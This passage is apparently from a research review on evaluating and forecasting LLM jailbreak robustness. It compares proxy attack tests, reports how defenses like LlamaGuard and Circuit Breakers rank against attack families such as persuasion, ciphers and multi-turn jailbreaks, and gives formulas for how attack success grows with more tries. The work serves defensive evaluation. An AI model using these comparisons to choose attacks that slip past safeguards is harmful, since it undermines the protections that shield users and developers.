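Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared a strong attack test with three tests that use less computing, on 33 small open models. The strong test combined six attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and a set of human-written jailbreaks. It tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests and counted a success if any of them worked. The simplest test sent each request once, with no disguise. It took about a second of computing per request, compared with about 29 minutes for the strong test.

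Across model families, results on the plain requests had a rank correlation of 0.94 with results on the strong test. The correlation was 0.79 for the test that interfered with the start of the model's answer and 0.90 for the test that interfered with the numbers representing its input. This is encouraging because the plain requests contained no jailbreaks but still predicted which models would resist jailbreaks best.

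Levels of attack success were much harder to predict. Plain requests generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models where the strong test succeeded almost every time. With fewer than 50 requests, the rankings became unreliable because robust models often scored zero by chance. Beyer and colleagues expect testers to need more requests as models improve.

The models also ranged from almost unprotected to specially hardened, which makes them easier to rank than several well-defended products would be. The strong test used only six established methods, three of which search for strings much as GCG does. We can't infer from a high correlation with these methods how the models would rank against an attack in code or over many turns.

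### Predicting a model's score from similar models

If two models respond to a few prompts in similar ways, they may also be vulnerable to the same extent. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, used this idea to estimate a new model's attack success rate without running a full test. They started with the responses of 79 models to 2,622 prompts. For a new model, the method works as follows:

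1. Send the model a few of the prompts.
2. Convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Place the model on a map with eight dimensions, where models that respond alike are close together.
4. Estimate its success rate from its position and the known rates of the other models.

The researchers randomly split the models into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated the split 200 times. They compared the map with several simpler predictors, including the average rate of all training models, the average for models from the same provider, and the new model's own success rate on the few prompts. They also tried a Rasch model, a statistical method that allows for some prompts being harder than others.

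With five prompts, the best combination of these methods was off by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. The judge used for these figures counted almost any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, although a stricter judge ranked the models similarly. Adding the map to the model's own success rate lowered the average error by about five points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

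These predictions are for new models on the same attacks. Helm and colleagues drew the few test prompts from the 2,622 they used to calculate each model's true success rate. They found that responses about one kind of harm helped predict success rates for others, and that harmless prompts predicted them about as well as a typical harmful category did. This suggests that models differ in their general willingness to comply, but the categories are kinds of harm rather than kinds of attack, so the finding isn't evidence about new attack families.

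The random split also makes the task easier than predicting results for future models. The collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, so one version could be in the training group and another in the test group. Training on older models and testing on newer ones would be more realistic. The method could still be useful after someone discovers a new attack, because a developer could run the attack on some models and estimate how the rest would hold up against it.

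### Does a defense keep its rank?

Security Cube, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests five defenses against 13 attack methods on two models, so it can show whether the best defense against one type of attack is also the best against another. SelfReminder adds a safety instruction, LlamaGuard is a guard model, Hidden State Guard is a detector that reads a model's activations, Aligner rewrites the model's answers, and Circuit Breakers is the training method that Nasr and colleagues later broke. The table shows how much each defense reduced the success rate of five of the attacks on Mistral 7B.

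| Attack | SelfReminder | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (altered templates) | 70% | 98% | 99% | 85% | 97% |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 55% | 90% | 100% | 57% | 60% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 1% | 33% | 100% | 2% | 68% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 15% | 21% | 32% | 65% | 63% |
| Multijail (other languages) | 78% | 87% | 20% | 34% | 86% |

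On both models, Hidden State Guard ranked first or tied for first against 11 of the 13 attacks, third against ActorBreaker, and last against Multijail.

We used the full results to test how well ranking the defenses by their average on 12 of the attacks predicts their order on the 13th. On Mistral, the median rank correlation across the 13 attacks is 0.9. The correlation is at least 0.5 for 11 of them, but 0.1 for ActorBreaker and −0.2 for Multijail.

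The defense rankings usually carried over, but not to the multi-turn attack or to Multijail, which uses other languages. The MLCommons taxonomy excludes both kinds of attack. A developer who chose a defense using a benchmark with the same exclusions could easily have picked Hidden State Guard, which did worst of the five against Multijail.

A defense's score also depends on the model it protects. SelfReminder reduced attack success by an average of 31% on Mistral and 91% on Llama 3 8B. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also add error. Xu and colleagues found that the success rate measured by one simple yes-or-no judge differed from human labels by 11.66 percentage points, while a judge made of several cooperating models differed by 0.34 points.

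### How success grows with more tries

Other researchers keep the attack the same and predict what would happen with a larger budget. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their main formula is:

1 − S(N) = (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

S(n) is the share of requests for which at least one of n tries succeeds, and N is the larger number of tries. The exponent α depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. To estimate it, the researchers count how often each request succeeds in 100 tries and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. A larger α means that the share of requests that have never succeeded falls faster as the number of tries grows.

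In the library example, suppose attackers get 60% of the endings within 100 tries each, and α is 0.4. The share still protected after 1,000 tries is 0.4 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%, so the attackers would have about 84% of the endings.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two judges. The formula's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate. The simpler method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. But a request with a true success chance of one in 200 has about a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries, and about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

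The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitalization succeeded less often on the first try than strings from ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, but more often within 15 tries.

The formula may not hold for many more tries or for other attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) used about 10,000 tries and found that success didn't follow a fixed power law, although its 400 prompts were too few to determine the curve's shape accurately at high numbers of tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a modified beta model fitted the paper's own attack poorly, because some requests succeeded on nearly every try and many others only rarely.

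### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may also want to know the risk from the most dangerous prompt among many thousands when there is time to test only a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each test prompt produces a particular harmful output. They then fit a straight line through the ten highest values on a transformed scale:

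−ln(−ln p) = c + d × ln n

Here p is the highest chance expected among n prompts, and c and d are fitted constants. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 questions to the library's chatbot has a 0.1% chance of revealing an ending, and d is 0.2. The formula then predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 questions has about a 6% chance.

For most of the misuse tests, the harmful output was a specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of that output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical model did worse, with an average error of 2.4 and forecasts that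 were too low 72% of the time.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to a real jailbreak test. The researchers sampled many responses to each prompt and looked for keywords that indicated useful instructions. They then forecast the highest chance that any one prompt would produce such a response. These forecasts were off by 0.17 on average. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether that chance would exceed 50%.

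These forecasts all assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. In the misuse tests, a single language model wrote all the prompts for each substance from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model they are attacking. A forecast for 90,000 prompts in the same style as the test prompts is little evidence of how a model will respond to the first prompt in a new style.

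### The gap between attacker and target

The attacker's skill matters too. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse, then had them use the PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo methods. Each pair's score was the success rate of its best method on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

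They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If a and t are the shares of questions that the attacker and target answer correctly, the capability gap and the predicted success rate S are:

gap = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

ln(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The formula predicts a 31% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The researchers assume that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. For that attacker, the formula predicts a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80% and 11% against one that scores 95%.

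A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for newer closed models attacked with the same four methods. A similar curve based only on the targets' capability explained 83% of the variation in how vulnerable they were, after the researchers excluded four early Llama models that were much more robust than it predicted. Extra safety training can evidently make a model more robust than its capability would suggest. Capability was a much weaker predictor of robustness in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge.

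The forecast for human attackers also assumes that current automated methods represent what people can do. Experts may spend hours on a single jailbreak instead of stopping after 25 tries, so a low success rate on this test wouldn't show that a model was safe from them.

### Why one method's curve doesn't forecast another

Feng and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1-mini show that a forecast can be accurate for one attack but badly wrong about the overall danger. The table gives success rates according to one of their two judges. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to rewrite harmful requests using a range of strategies.

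| Attack method | Forecast for 1,000 tries | Actual rate after 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| Random text changes | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Every forecast was within about three percentage points of the actual rate. But the forecast for ADV-LLM contained no information about Jailbreak-R1. A developer who tested only ADV-LLM would expect about a quarter of the requests to remain unanswered after 1,000 tries, while Jailbreak-R1 could get almost all of them answered.

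The starting success rate and α both describe how one attack method does against one model, as scored by one judge, and both can change with the method. The capability curve has the same weakness. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods moved the curve and made it steeper. They also warn that a weak model trained specifically to attack others could do much better than its general capability suggests.

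To forecast results for a new family, we would need to know how much these numbers vary between families. Extra tries with the same method don't show that, so we would need results from many families. Even then, the new family could be unlike all of them.

### Testing only on later attacks

The most direct test would freeze the defenses and wait for new attacks:

1. Save exact copies of several defended models on a given date, and freeze a taxonomy on the same date.
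2. Score each defense on attacks published before the date.
3. Collect the attacks published over the following year, and have people who don't know the results sort them into the frozen taxonomy or "none of these".
4. Run the later attacks on the saved models, with the same judge, number of tries and limit on false positives.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the earlier and later scores, separately for known families and new ones.

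Piet and colleagues tested an unchanged detector on jailbreaks from later months, but they didn't compare the rankings of several defenses or separate new jailbreak families from new versions of old ones.

Xu and colleagues list the year of each attack and defense, which makes a rough version of the test possible. Two of their defenses, SelfReminder and LlamaGuard, and five of their attacks date from 2023. The other eight attacks are from 2024 or 2025. The table shows the average reduction in attack success.

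| Defense and model | Attacks from 2023 | Attacks from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SelfReminder on Mistral 7B | 51% | 18% |
| SelfReminder on Llama 3 8B | 89% | 92% |
| LlamaGuard on Mistral 7B | 72% | 66% |
| LlamaGuard on Llama 3 8B | 43% | 68% |

The later attacks were not consistently harder to stop. SelfReminder did much worse against them on Mistral, but LlamaGuard did much better on Llama. However, some of the 2023 attacks may have appeared after the defenses. Llama 3 also came out in 2024, so its safety training may have covered some of the earlier attacks. Two defenses are too few for a useful rank correlation.

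Publication date is also an imperfect measure of novelty. A 2025 paper can describe a new method in an old family, so the test needs a frozen taxonomy. Most later attacks won't target the saved defenses, so a full test would also give attackers time to adapt each new attack to each defense.

The test is easiest with models that anyone can download and store. Developers of hosted models often retire old versions, and Helm and colleagues report that some of the versions they tested are already deprecated. For hosted models, the developer or an outside evaluator would have to agree in advance to keep a working copy, including its detectors and added instructions.
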